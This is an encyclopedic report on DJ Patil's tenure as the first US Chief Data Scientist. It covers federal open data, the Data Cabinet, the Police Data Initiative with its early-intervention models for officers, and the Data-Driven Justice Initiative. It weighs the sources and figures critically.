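# DJ Patil as US Chief Data Scientist, 2015–2017, and the responsible use of data

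## The office, its mission and federal open data

DJ Patil was the first US Chief Data Scientist. President Barack Obama appointed him in February 2015 to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science and technology, and he left with the administration in January 2017. He worked mainly on open data, meaning data that the government publishes in computer-readable form for anyone to download and reuse; a programme to get police departments to publish their records; a programme to keep people with mental illness from cycling through local jails; and a plan for medical research on a very large group of volunteers.

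Patil trained as an applied mathematician. As a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, he used public data from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to improve weather forecasting. He ran the data products team at LinkedIn from 2008 to 2011. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *An Exit Interview With U.S. Chief Data Scientist DJ Patil* (2016), he confirmed that his White House job would end on 20 January 2017. CDO Club, an association of data executives, described him as a former official on 21 March 2017 in *Dr. DJ Patil, Former White House Chief Data Scientist* (2017). The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, mistakenly gives May 2017 as his departure date.

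The job came with very little formal power. The 1976 Act that governs OSTP allows the office to lead efforts across agencies and work with states, cities, companies and universities, according to Wikipedia's *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. In a blog post quoted by Federal News Network's *White House hires DJ Patil, jumps into the chief data officer pool* (2015), Megan Smith, the federal chief technology officer, announced that Patil would help shape policy, foster partnerships and recruit data scientists. Binding instructions to agencies about their data came from the Office of Management and Budget, and Patil could not make an agency publish a dataset or hire a data officer. In practice he worked by bringing people together. He said in FedScoop's *Obama's biggest achievement in tech?* that in the jail programme his office served as "an excuse in many ways, or an accelerant" for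 local officials who did not normally talk to each other, and this seems to describe much of his other work too.

### The memo and the mission

Patil set out his plans on 20 February 2015 in *A Memo to the American People*. He named four activities:

- working out how federal data could bring the greatest social return
- creating nationwide data policies, so that agencies could share services
- agreeing good practice in data management with agencies, and making sure that their databases would last
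- recruiting data scientists into public service and keeping them there

He also named three priorities, which were precision medicine (fitting treatment to a patient's genes, environment and way of life), "usable data products" and responsible data science. Patil argued for data products in the memo because open data is "necessary, but not always sufficient" to create value. His example was an MRI scan. The scanner's output is a string of 0s and 1s, which is of no use to a patient until a computer renders it as a picture. In 2015 he told Andrew Flowers of the news site FiveThirtyEight that raw infrared readings from a satellite help almost nobody, but can go on top of a weather map once they are turned into image tiles.

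If Patil was right about this, the number of files a government puts online is a poor measure of success, because somebody still has to clean, combine and present them, which takes money and staff. Agencies' chief information officers, who run their computer systems, were mostly interested in open data, but many said they struggled to find resources for it, according to the CIO Council's *State of Federal IT Report*.

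The office's mission statement changed during Patil's tenure. In the version he gave Flowers, the aim was to release the power of data responsibly, "for the benefit of the American public", and to maximize the nation's return on its investment in data. In December 2016 he told Science Friday that the mission, worked out with the president, was "to responsibly unleash the power of data to benefit all Americans". This version dropped the return on investment and added the word "all". Patil stressed that word, saying in the same interview that a technology is neither radical nor revolutionary unless it benefits every single person.

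### What "responsibly" meant

Responsible use of data, in its narrowest sense, meant protecting privacy. Patil told Flowers that opening up data mostly meant taking care not to expose anyone to risk. In the memo he went further and promised that data policy would also consider "societal, ethical, and moral consequences". By the end of his term, he was telling Science Friday that "just because we can, doesn't always mean we should." One of his examples was housing, where a landlord can use an old eviction record against a tenant who may have no way to find out whether the record is true or to get it corrected.

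He also thought that anyone learning to work with data, including economists and engineers, should study ethics and security as core subjects, not electives. Ethics would let them discuss whether a use of data was acceptable, and security mattered because someone who builds a database has to know how an attacker might get the data out. RAND's *Getting the Most Out of Data Science* (2016), an account of a talk he gave that November, compares data work to medicine, where few people would want a doctor with no grounding in ethics.

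For Patil, using data responsibly could also mean sharing it. In a 2019 interview with Jeff Kampfe, in *On Data Ethics*, he said that locking data up can be an abuse too. He gave the example of a family who want their child's data opened in the hope of a cure for the child's rare genetic disease.

All this is hard to apply as a standard for federal agencies because it is not obvious what an agency would have to do to fail it. The privacy review was the only part with a procedure in federal open data, and Obama had ordered it two years before Patil arrived.

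### The civil rights report

In May 2016, the White House published a report on big data and civil rights, the fullest official statement on the ethics of using data. It followed a 90-day review of big data and privacy in 2014, led by John Podesta, a senior Obama adviser. The review had warned that automated decisions could discriminate even when no one intended it.

The 2016 report covered credit, hiring, higher education and criminal justice. A summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *White House Releases Report on Big Data and Discrimination* sorts the dangers into bad inputs (data that are incomplete, out of date or unrepresentative) and opaque algorithms that turn people away without showing why. Nextgov's *White House* (2016) gives several examples. A lender could use phone bills or education to score somebody with no credit history, which might help that person get a first loan. But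 if the lender also looks at social connections, an applicant whose friends rarely borrow may score badly. In hiring, if an employer's software finds a pattern of people who live near the office staying longer, it may mark down applicants who live further away. Because neighbourhoods differ by race and income, the software can then also select by race and income.

The report proposed the principle of "equal opportunity by design", together with ways for people to correct their data and appeal against decisions. It also recommended more research, a more diverse technical workforce and standards for both government and business. The report was not binding, since its purpose was "not to offer remedies" but to identify the issues and prompt research and action, according to the White House announcement reproduced in The Living Library's *Big Risks, Big Opportunities*.

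Patil was clearly one of the senior officials behind the White House report on big data and civil rights, but the evidence does not show that he was its sole or main author. In mathbabe's *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil called the report "remarkable" and named three authors: Smith, Patil and Cecilia Muñoz, who headed the president's Domestic Policy Council. But the title O'Neil gave for the report is the title of the White House announcement, so she may have listed the people who signed the announcement. Patil told Science Friday that "we've written a number of White House reports", including this one.

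### How federal open data worked

Most of the federal government's open data policy and infrastructure was in place before Patil took the job. Data.gov, its public catalogue of datasets, dates from 2009. On 9 May 2013 Obama signed Executive Order 13642, *Making Open and Machine Readable the New Default for Government Information*. The order applied that default to new and modernised information, so agencies now needed a reason to withhold data, where previously they had needed one to publish it.

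The Office of Management and Budget issued an Open Data Policy the same month, and agencies had to carry it out. At every stage of a dataset's life, from collection onwards, they had to analyse the risks to privacy, confidentiality and security and identify what they should not release. Each agency's senior privacy official oversaw this review. Agencies used a common format to describe the data they could release, so that people could find it through Data.gov. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's property and purchasing, owns and manages the site. Agencies then reported their progress every quarter against a government-wide goal.

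Obama could only request that independent agencies follow the order, and it gave the public no right to sue if an agency published nothing.

In the White House's *Two Years of Transformative Open Data for Public Good* (2015), Patil put the catalogue at more than 130,000 datasets. By September 2016 it held nearly 200,000, according to the White House's *Data by the People, for the People* (2016). Agencies were carrying out an order that predated Patil's appointment, so the growth can't be credited to him. The count is also a weak measure because one survey can appear in the catalogue as hundreds of files. The CIO Council conceded that the broader economic and civic effects of open data were difficult to measure.

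In Patil's time, the White House mostly added efforts to get the data used. It held four round tables on open data in spring 2016 and its first Open Data Summit that September. NOAA began sharing weather and environmental data with Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and the Open Cloud Consortium. Patil listed this NOAA project in the progress report covered by Nextgov's *Six Months In, White House Data Scientist Reflects on Progress* (2015). The nearest thing to the "data products" of his memo was the Opportunity Project, which began in March 2016. Technology companies and non-profits worked with federal agencies and local communities to turn federal and local data into tools, such as one for finding an affordable home near transport and jobs. Patil includes the project among his office's responsibilities in his LinkedIn CV.

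### Chief data officers and the Data Cabinet

Patil's more distinctive contribution was to bring together agencies' chief data officers, the officials responsible for how each agency manages and uses its data. The group was called the Data Cabinet and met once a month. Federal News Network noted at the time that agencies had been creating chief data officer posts for about six months when Patil arrived.

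William Brantley, a training administrator at the US Patent and Trademark Office, described the Data Cabinet in *The Data Briefing* (2016) as essentially a community of practice, a group of people in the same line of work who share methods. The aim was for members to write down their problems so that each agency did not have to solve them from scratch. Many of the problems were not technical. Kris Rowley, chief data officer of the GSA, estimated in Nextgov's *How the 'Data Cabinet' Could Break Down Project Barriers* (2016) that technical projects took up less than 5 percent of his time. He spent more of it explaining to colleagues why they should share data at all.

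The group was still at an early stage when Patil left. Rowley said in FedScoop's *Obama 'data cabinet' says close relationship with agency CIOs is crucial* that, in December 2016, its members had not yet agreed on what a government chief data officer should do or what skills a government data scientist needed. They had agreed that a chief data officer must have a good relationship with the agency's chief information officer.

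Patil's own figures for the number of data officers vary. In September 2016 he said the Data Cabinet had about 24 chief data officers. That December he told FedScoop that more than 24 agencies had some type of chief data official, and told Science Friday that there were over 40 chief data scientists or chief data officers. His CV says about 40, and the CDO Club wrote "nearly 40". He was most likely counting agencies for the lower figure and individual posts for the higher one. The higher figure includes chief data scientists and seems to count bodies inside departments separately, since he mentioned the National Institutes of Health, which belongs to the health department, alongside whole departments such as Commerce. A reasonable reading is that there were about 40 posts across about two dozen agencies. These figures don't show how many of the posts exist because of him. His CV says in one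 place that his efforts "led to" them and in another that he "helped establish" them, and the second wording is safer.

### What he left undone, and what he came to think

In a December 2016 interview with FedScoop, Patil acknowledged two gaps. Staff had been trying since the launch of Data.gov to find a good way to hear from its users, but "no one's figured out a good way to make that scalable on a website". Agencies therefore had no systematic way to learn which datasets people wanted or could not use, which was a serious gap given Patil's view that data are only worth what people can do with them. The government also had no answer for researchers who kept asking where to put their data when their funding had run out or their computers were getting old.

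He also said he had never had time to get a good curriculum on ethics and security into every training programme in data and technology, or to make it easier for people to move between industry and government without seeming to have sold out. The second goal came from what he considered the administration's main achievement in technology, which was that technologists were now in the room when officials made policy.

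Patil later put less faith in formal rules. In 2019 he told Kampfe that codes of ethics and professional oaths are "necessary, but not sufficient", because they do little to police an organisation. He, Hilary Mason and Mike Loukides had proposed checking five things when building a data product: consent, clarity, consistency, control (with transparency) and consequences (with harm). They started from the Nuremberg Code, the rules on consent in medical experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors, and asked what it would have needed to cover if the Nazis had had modern databases. They concluded that consent is good but not enough. Patil also wanted the people a technology will affect to be present while it is being built, and a public body, modelled on the federal consumer finance watchdog, to oversee the use of personal data.

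At a Georgetown event on 4 November, most likely in 2025, he said that legislation had been largely ineffective against the misuse of data. (The report in The Hoya gives no year, but it refers to data breaches in 2024 and Donald Trump's "first term" as past events.) He advised students to join the companies and change them from within, with legal protection for whistleblowers. He was by then a partner in a venture capital firm, so this route was close to his own. The advice is also slightly at odds with his wish in 2019 for a watchdog, which would need legislation to have any real power.

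### Whether the work outlasted him

Asked in 2016 how the gains would last, Patil pointed to the Data Cabinet. "Those are all career people," he told FedScoop, meaning that they would stay when political appointees like him left. The gains lasted fairly well for the first few years. OSTP shrank from 135 staff to 45 under Trump, but the budget office held a round table on open data in July 2017, and the administration later made the use of data as a strategic asset one of its government-wide goals, which OSTP helped lead.

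Congress then imposed requirements that an adviser could not. The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which Trump signed in 2019, requires every federal agency to appoint a chief data officer, and a statutory CDO Council (2021) brings these officers together. More than 60 officers and representatives attended its first meeting in January 2020, according to *Federal Chief Data Officers Council Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2020). Agencies' data inventories and the federal data catalogue are now required by statute too. Patil had been out of office for about two years when the law passed, so it is better evidence that the idea had gained acceptance than of his own work.

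His own post had no such protection and depended on each president. The Biden administration appointed Denice Ross. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that she repeated Patil's mission statement word for word when she took over. Dominique Duval-Diop held the post by April 2024. The second Trump administration appears not to have named a successor.

Patil's hope faced a harder test in 2025. On 30 April, at least 17 of the senior posts that the 2018 law requires were vacant because of resignations, retirements and layoffs, according to a Data Foundation count reported in FedManager's *Top Data Leadership Jobs Sit Vacant as Trump Administration Purges Statistics*. The count covers chief data officers, evaluation officers and statistical officials. Career status, which had protected these officials through the change of president in 2017, did not protect them from a president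 who set out to cut the career workforce.

In January 2025 agencies also took many datasets offline as they hurried to remove material on gender, on diversity, equity and inclusion, and on climate, Ross wrote in *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* (2025). Press reports often put the loss at 3,000 datasets, a figure that comes from a drop in the Data.gov counter. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* explained in August 2026 that this figure is misleading because the counter also changes when agencies reorganise their websites. For that reason it once rose by 6,000 in a month and fell by 2,000 the next. Most of what agencies took down came back. The federation counts only data products that the government has ended for good or stripped of substantive content, and its total stood at 28 in July 2026. Hundreds of continuing datasets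 had also lost variables, most often gender identity, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity.

Agencies sometimes gave reasons. The January takedowns were to comply with executive orders that Trump signed on his first day. The Department of Agriculture called its survey of food insecurity "redundant", and its statistics service said that a survey of mink farms was no longer necessary. Other collections stopped without announcement. The federation accepts that every administration retires some data, and it left one set of statistics out of its count because the agency had documented sound technical reasons. But Ross, who now directs the federation's data policy work, has written that data conflicting with the administration's priorities, or likely to reflect badly on its policies, seem to be especially at risk.

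Much of this was probably lawful under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal surveys and forms, according to the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*. An agency must usually give public notice before it changes a survey, but it can end one without notice unless a regulation requires the survey. Similarly, Obama's open data order required agencies to publish the data they had, but not to keep collecting it.

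The second Trump administration has not given up on open data in general. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pay for federal datasets in formats suited to training AI models. USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government statistics, welcomed the request. Ross has moved the monitoring outside government, to a Data Policy Institute that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) opened in June. The Data Rescue Project sees the loss of staff who prepare and document datasets as the long-term threat to many of those that remain.

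## The Police Data Initiative

The Police Data Initiative, which the White House launched in May 2015, asked local police departments to publish records of their officers' dealings with the public. It followed the killing of Michael Brown by a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014. During the protests afterwards, people wanted to know how many Americans the police kill each year, and the government could not tell them. The White House had no power to order police departments to report the figures because US policing is mostly local, as Clarence Wardell, one of the initiative's organisers, explained in Data Skeptic's *The Police Data Initiative and the Data Driven Justice Initiative*. Congress had told the attorney general in 1994 to collect data on police use of force, but the law did not require departments to provide it, according to Reason's *Most Police Forces Still Refuse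 Transparency When it Comes to Use-of-Force Statistics*.

In December 2014 Obama set up the Task Force on 21st Century Policing, whose members included police leaders, activists and civil rights lawyers. The task force held hearings around the country and made 59 recommendations. Wardell counted 14 that dealt with transparency, data or technology, and said that many of the others were about training. But Patil said in a recorded course, *How can a data scientist influence policy?*, that the majority involved technology and data.

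Wardell, who had come to the White House on a fellowship for technologists, ran the initiative with Denice Ross, who would later hold Patil's post, and Lynn Overmann. Patil's own part is less clear, but his office seems to have supplied technical advice, contacts and a public advocate, while Wardell and his colleagues did most of the daily work. Wardell said that "a lot of this work" came out of Patil's portfolio, and that the organisers made sure data scientists were at the early meetings. Patil said in the course that being chief data scientist had got him a seat at the table, and that "it wasn't my idea, it was our collective ideas". Megan Smith and Roy Austin, an official at the Domestic Policy Council, signed the launch announcement.

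### The pledge

A few departments were already publishing this kind of data. In December 2014 Dallas had released twelve years of records on shootings by its officers, including the officers' names, and Montgomery County in Maryland had released similar data on traffic stops. The organisers wanted to find such departments and help others copy them.

To join, a police chief and a mayor's office agreed to release at least three datasets on encounters between police and the public, such as stops, uses of force, complaints or assaults on officers. The White House's *Building on the President's Call to Action to Leverage Open Data* asked for one record per incident in a machine-readable format, so yearly totals in a PDF did not qualify. Each jurisdiction named someone to see the work through, and every week or two these people joined a half-hour call to compare successes and problems. Wardell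 put hesitant chiefs in touch with chiefs who had already published. The files stayed on local websites. The Police Foundation, a research non-profit, kept an index of links to them, and neither it nor the White House collected any data.

The organisers set no deadline and no common standard. Wardell wanted departments to build a process they could repeat, and he thought a deadline would encourage them to rush out a single file. State and local laws differ on what a department can publish, and a strict standard would have kept some departments out. Some had only three or four officers and could manage little more than a spreadsheet. Wardell expected residents to complain if the data were poor, because the promise was to them, not to the White House.

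As a result, nobody could reliably compare one department with another. At a White House event in April 2016, some departments said they counted an officer raising a weapon as a use of force, and others said that threatening language might count, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Lessons learned from a year of opening police data*. A department that counts every drawn gun will look more violent than one that counts only blows and shots, even if their officers behave the same way. Patil told Science Friday that people could use the data to compare one town's stop and search rates with another's. Without shared definitions, those comparisons could easily be wrong.

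The records also had errors and gaps. Data Skeptic's host described students in Los Angeles who found an apparent spike in crime at noon every day, most likely because the software had filled in noon as a default time. Wardell warned analysts to find out who had entered the data, and how, before drawing conclusions.

### How far it spread

The number of jurisdictions grew quickly, although the count of datasets is as weak a measure here as for federal open data. The first row below comes from the White House's *Launching the Police Data Initiative*, and the September 2016 row comes from a TechCrunch interview with Patil, excerpted in NFOIC's *White House’s DJ Patil wants to disrupt the criminal justice system*. The June 2016 and September 2017 figures come from a review in the Open Government Partnership's *Build Safer Communities with Police Open Data*. The partnership is an international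 body in which governments make transparency pledges and independent reviewers check them.

| Date | Jurisdictions | Datasets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 21 | 101 promised | White House |
| October 2015 | 26 | 40 | White House |
| April 2016 | 53 | over 90 | Sunlight Foundation |
| June 2016 | 57 | 136 | Open Government Partnership |
| September 2016 | 75 | over 150 | NFOIC |
| September 2017 | 135 | 295 | Open Government Partnership |

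The last row averages about 2.2 datasets per jurisdiction. Each had pledged at least three, so some had clearly fallen short, and probably many had. The 135 jurisdictions were less than 1 percent of the country's more than 17,000 police agencies. But they included several of the largest, such as New York and Philadelphia, and the 57 jurisdictions taking part in June 2016 already covered about 40 million people.

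(In December 2016 Patil told Science Friday that the initiative covered 95 million people in 139 jurisdictions. He seems to have mixed it up with the White House programme on local jails, for which he gave FedScoop almost identical figures that month.)

The Open Government Partnership's reviewer rated the initiative's gain in access to information "major" and called the release of so much police data unprecedented. The datasets on shootings and use of force mattered most, because so little of that information was public. The reviewer rated the gain in civic participation only "marginal". The initiative had held some promising events, such as one in New Orleans where young people learning to code worked on police data alongside the chief, but these were one-offs. It had also made little progress on tools to help departments extract and publish their data.

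Some departments found that publishing data was not enough. Wendy Harn, chief data officer of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, said at the April 2016 event that she had thought "a daily data dump was being transparent", but "it really isn't". Her department added charts and explanations of its categories, which is close to what Patil meant by data products.

### Victims in the data

Open police records can expose victims even when they contain no names. If a record gives the date and block of a domestic assault, and the block has only six houses, the neighbours can probably work out who called the police, and an abuser may learn where a former partner now lives. Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, warned about this at the April event, adding that details such as age or race can identify someone where few people share them. Fear of being identified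 may also stop victims from going to the police. The Sunlight Foundation cites a survey by the National Domestic Violence Hotline in which 60 percent of women who had not dealt with the police after an incident said they had wanted privacy.

If a department withholds these records, nobody outside it can see how it handles sexual assault or domestic violence. Smith wanted departments to look for safer ways to use the data before concluding "Oh, we can't post that", as she put it in Nextgov's *White House Wants Techies to Delve Into Police Data*. In January 2016 the Orlando police went through their data with victims' advocates to discuss what they could and should publish, and the White House devoted the first day of its April event to the subject. The National Network to End Domestic Violence issued detailed guidance in June 2017. The Open Government Partnership's reviewer noted that this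 guidance did not appear to be the initiative's own work, and that the initiative still had no explicit plan for victims' privacy. The initiative did not require departments to follow any de-identification rule before publishing, so each department decided for itself what publishing "responsibly" meant.

### Predicting which officers are at risk

The initiative's second strand involved confidential data. Many departments have an early intervention system, software that flags officers who seem likely to be involved in a harmful incident so that a supervisor can offer training or support. Hardly anyone had studied which warning signs to look for. At the launch, twelve departments agreed to share data with researchers who would try to find out. A University of Chicago team under Rayid Ghani conducted the main study with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department in North Carolina.

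*Human Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville* (Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) reports that a White House press release nearly ended the project because it did not make clear that the open data and the officer data were separate. Officers thought the researchers would publish their home addresses. The team went on patrol with officers and met a group of them, including some who had objected, which settled most of the worries.

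Charlotte's old system flagged an officer who passed a fixed threshold, such as three uses of force within 90 days. It applied the same thresholds to a midnight shift in a high-crime area as to a morning shift in the business district. At one point it flagged nearly two-thirds of the force in a year.

In *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (2016), Carton, Helsby and colleagues described replacing the thresholds with a model that learned from the department's records to predict which officers would have an "adverse event" in the next year. The records, with names removed, included 14 million dispatches, 1.6 million traffic stops, and officers' training, second jobs, internal affairs files and the arrests they made. The best model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about an officer. The team trained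 it on earlier years and tested it on later ones, so it could not use information from the future.

An adverse event was one in which internal affairs had found the officer at fault. This covered unjustified force, sustained complaints, and preventable car accidents and injuries. In an early post on the project, Carton, Joseph and colleagues said that most adverse incidents were accidents or injuries to officers, so a high score didn't necessarily mean the officer was likely to hurt someone. They also warned that if a department's internal investigations are biased, a model trained on them may repeat the bias.

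*Early Intervention Systems* (Helsby, Carton and colleagues, 2018) reported preliminary results in which the new system wrongly flagged 20 percent fewer officers than the old one and correctly flagged 75 percent more. As a hypothetical example, if the old system flagged 40 officers correctly and 100 wrongly, the new one would flag 70 correctly and 80 wrongly. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 29 percent to 47 percent.

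The real shares were much lower, at least in the 2016 paper, which gives the counts. The old system made 43 correct flags and 624 wrong ones, and the new one made 48 correct and 427 wrong. Correct flags rose from about 6 percent of all flags to 10 percent, so nine in ten flagged officers would still not have had an adverse event. The old system was poor, flagging 52 percent of the officers who went on to have an adverse event and 44 percent of those who didn't. The new one flagged 58 percent and 30 percent, a real improvement, mostly because it wrongly flagged fewer officers.

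Other reports on the project give different figures. Data Science for Social Good's *Police Project Update* claims 10 to 20 percent more correct flags and at least 50 percent fewer wrong ones. Much of the variation probably comes from where the team set the cut-off, since flagging more officers produces more correct flags but also more wrong ones.

### Patil's claim about stressful calls

Patil often drew the lesson from this work that a distressing call may affect how an officer handles the next encounter. Science Friday credits him with noticing that a number of bad encounters came just after an officer had answered a suicide or domestic violence call. At the April 2016 event, he asked whether it was right to send an officer straight back on patrol after a domestic violence call with children in the home, and suggested, "Maybe they need a pause."

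Joe Walsh, a member of the research team, said in *Big Data And Bad Cops* (2016), a report by Charlotte's public radio station WFAE, that officers who had recently been on more suicide or domestic violence calls were more likely to have an adverse event. Mother Jones' *How Science Could Help Prevent Police Shootings* (2016) reported that officers with several such calls close together drew many more complaints. Officers in Charlotte had suggested suicide calls as a warning sign, and Naveed and colleagues say these calls turned out to be among the best predictors.

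Patil's version goes further than the published evidence. Walsh described a higher risk at some later point, which doesn't show that the harm comes on the next call. Carton and colleagues name an officer's past internal affairs record as the strongest predictor. In their exploratory analysis of individual dispatches, the most useful signals were the travel time to the scene and the type of call. Hours on duty also mattered, which fits the idea that strain plays a part. Their one example of an officer going from suicide calls to a violent encounter comes from outside their data. A Texas policeman had answered two suicide calls earlier in his shift before he drew his gun on children at a pool party.

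The findings are also only correlations. Officers who get many distressing calls may work in areas where every kind of incident is more common. The model included neighbourhood data, but the researchers did not claim to have isolated a cause. Giving officers a break after such a call still seems sensible and humane, but the Charlotte study did not test whether it prevents harm.

### Whether intervening helps

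A system can pick out the right officers and still achieve nothing if the training or counselling doesn't work. To test whether these interventions worked, Naveed and colleagues planned to compare officers just inside the riskiest 5 percent with those just outside. The two groups should be very similar apart from the flag, so a later difference in their behaviour would suggest that intervening had an effect.

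Charlotte began using the system in late 2017 or early 2018. Each month a police captain received a list of the riskiest 5 percent of officers and decided what to do about them. By 2020, Ghani's team had been unable to link the system to fewer complaints or less misconduct, he said in Bloomberg's *Cities Turn to Software to Predict When Police Will Go Rogue*. Bloomberg paraphrased him as saying its impact was "modest at best".

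Later research is mixed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Police Early Intervention System* (2026) covers more than 2,000 officers in Phoenix between 2016 and 2020. The system's thresholds predicted problems poorly, and problem behaviour did not fall significantly after Phoenix introduced it. Phoenix used the older, threshold-based kind of system, so these findings are stronger evidence against thresholds than against models like Charlotte's.

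*Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) offers a better case for prediction, using records from Chicago. The riskiest 1 percent of officers there were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit misconduct on duty. But the riskiest 5 percent accounted for only about 22 percent of it, so preventing all misconduct in that group would still leave most of the problem. Counting an officer's past complaints provided much of the predictive value of the more complex model, which helps departments that can't afford a data science team. Stoddard and colleagues estimate that using predictions to target training would save the public money, but they assume that the training cuts misconduct by 20 percent. A randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago officers found that one course reduced uses of force and discretionary arrests, but training officers flagged as high-risk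 has not yet been shown to work as well.

Patil told Science Friday that people need to see how the algorithms used in predictive policing are chosen and what data go into them. Predictive policing usually means forecasting where crime will happen or who will commit it. Without that openness, he said, the software could become "some artificial justification of stop and frisk". Civil liberties groups were more open to using such tools to find police misconduct. In 2016, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 16 other organisations argued that police should be at least as eager to use them for this purpose as to predict crime, according to Chicago Booth Review (2021). An ACLU analyst added that officers deserve fairness too, and that a person should review the decisions.

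The Charlotte work passed Patil's test at first because the researchers published their code. In 2018, the University of Chicago licensed the technology to Benchmark Analytics, a company it partly owns, and Benchmark keeps its changes to the model secret. The officers' scores are confidential whether or not the code is public, so if an officer kills someone, the public may never learn whether the software had flagged that officer months before.

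### Police open data in 2025 and 2026

The initiative's index was still online in August 2026 but shows little sign of upkeep. The Police Foundation, now called the National Policing Institute, runs it with support from a Justice Department office. The home page refers to more than 130 agencies, while the *FAQ* refers to more than 120 agencies and more than 200 datasets, which shows no growth from the 295 datasets in 2017. In May 2026 the copyright notice still ended in 2022, and the featured news used one of the operator's old names. Agencies can still join, and they still choose what to publish.

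The data sit on local websites, so neglecting the index does not remove them. But departments can also stop updating their own files, and the original pledge did not oblige them to continue. The Los Angeles police were among the first to join the initiative. According to SpotCrime, a company that maps crime data and depends on such feeds, their main crime dataset stopped at 30 December 2024 in early 2025, and when updates resumed, each contained only a few incidents.

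Wardell had hoped that laws would replace the initiative after four or five years. California and some other states had begun to require reports on stops or force while he was still in the White House, and the FBI started a national collection on use of force in January 2019. Outsiders still compile much of the data, as newspapers did when they began counting police killings. Davis Vanguard's *Independent Data Projects Fill Gaps in Police Misconduct Transparency* (2026) describes independent projects that compile public records on misconduct, officers' past jobs and use of force. One of them, the National Police Index, tracks officers' employment histories, which a department's own file of stops or complaints would not show.

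## The Data-Driven Justice Initiative

The White House launched the Data-Driven Justice Initiative in June 2016 to keep two groups out of local jails: people who need treatment more than punishment, and people who are there only because they can't pay bail. Local jails mostly hold people who are awaiting trial or serving short sentences. More than 11 million people a year pass through the country's 3,100 jails, at a cost to local governments of about $22 billion, according to the White House's *Call to Action*. Many face only minor, non-violent charges. Valerie Jarrett, a senior adviser to Obama, said at the launch that they stay for 23 days on average and that only 5 percent go on to prison, Government Technology reported.

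The 11 million is almost certainly a count of admissions, so someone jailed four times in a year is counted four times. That fits the White House's focus on people who keep returning to jail. The data company Appriss analysed 9.8 million bookings from 2015 and found more than 276,000 people with four or more, according to Healthcare Innovation's *White House Announces Data-Driven Initiative to Reduce Overreliance on ER Care* (2016). Those people accounted for at least 11 percent of the bookings.

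The White House also said that 64 percent of people in jail have a mental illness. Batistich, Evans and Phillips (2021), in *Reducing Re-arrests through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*, explain that this figure uses a broad definition that includes minor conditions and substance abuse. They put the share with a severe illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, at about a quarter.

Each city, county or state that joined made three commitments:

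- to link records from the justice and health systems, find the "frequent utilizers" who cycle through jails, emergency rooms and shelters, and connect them to care
- to equip police and other first responders to calm a mental health crisis and take the person to treatment instead of jail, which is known as diversion
- to work towards pretrial risk assessment, a statistical score that helps a court decide whether to release a defendant before trial

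As with police data, the organisers looked for places that already had a method and tried to spread it. *Growing Number of Communities are Using Data to Improve Policing*, by Davis, Austin and Patil, named San Antonio and Miami as the models. Lynn Overmann and Kelly Jin, both OSTP advisers, helped launch the initiative, and Jin worked on spreading it to more places. Patil was its best-known advocate. He told Science Friday that his team had brought technologists, police chiefs, medical staff and activists together in a room at the White House.

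### Linking the records

Patil described the basic method in the same interview. A city uses its justice records to list the people who keep returning to jail, which takes little more than a spreadsheet. It then gives the list to the hospitals. Health staff match the names against their own patients, find those who also keep turning up in emergency rooms, and arrange treatment.

The information mostly goes from the police to the health system. When a county wants researchers to study the whole group, it can remove the names first. In Johnson County, Kansas, the technology department matched people across systems by name, date of birth and social security number, then replaced those details with a code. Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, warned that someone might still recognise a person in such a file because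 it holds so much about each one, so they worked on secure servers under a strict agreement. Patil told FedScoop that no data went to the federal government.

Jin recalled on Data Skeptic that communities told her HIPAA, the US health privacy law, was "a huge problem" and that even their lawyers weren't sure what it allowed. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote guidance for them, which its Office for Civil Rights presented in *Data Driven Justice* (2016). The guidance is still in place as HHS's *May a covered entity collect, use, and disclose criminal justice data*.

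A hospital or clinic may collect a patient's arrest and jail records to improve treatment, and HIPAA then protects those records like any other health information the provider holds. Several providers may hire one contractor to link their data. A provider may also tell a housing agency what the agency needs to know to help with a patient's care, without the patient's signed permission.

The rules on telling the police are stricter. A provider may give them a patient's information to prevent a serious and imminent threat, such as a suicide, or when an officer has the patient in custody and says the information is needed for that person's care or for safety. Otherwise it usually needs the patient's permission, so a hospital couldn't normally give police dispatchers a standing list of its patients, although Patil's summary on Science Friday, in which dispatchers learn to send a person to treatment,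 might suggest that it could.

Custody has a broad meaning here and includes people who aren't free to leave while an officer decides whether to take them to treatment. Diversion would be hard without this rule, but it also means an officer can gain access to someone's medical information by detaining them. HIPAA doesn't bind most police departments, so it doesn't limit how they use mental health notes they gathered themselves. Other laws may, and federal rules give extra protection to addiction treatment records.

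Using data "responsibly" in this initiative therefore meant controlling who could see which data. Counties generally did not need permission from the people they listed, who might never learn they were on a list.

### What happened in Miami-Dade

The White House's main example was Miami-Dade County in Florida. It said that 97 people with serious mental illness had cost the public millions, and that after the county responded by training police and 911 dispatchers to handle mental health crises, arrests and the jail population fell. The table compares the White House's figures with those from two local sources. The local figures for costs and days come from the University of South Florida's original analysis, as reported in the Eleventh Judicial Circuit Criminal Mental Health Project's *CMHP Heavy Users Data Analysis*. The rest come from *Jail diversion* (Leifman and Coffey, 2020), written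 by a county judge and a staff member of the diversion programme.

| | White House, 2016 | Local figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the 97 people | $13.7 million over 4 years | $12.6 million over 5 years |
| Their days in jail, hospital and emergency rooms | over 39,000 | 39,440 |
| Crisis calls | nearly 50,000 | 49,250 (2010–2014) |
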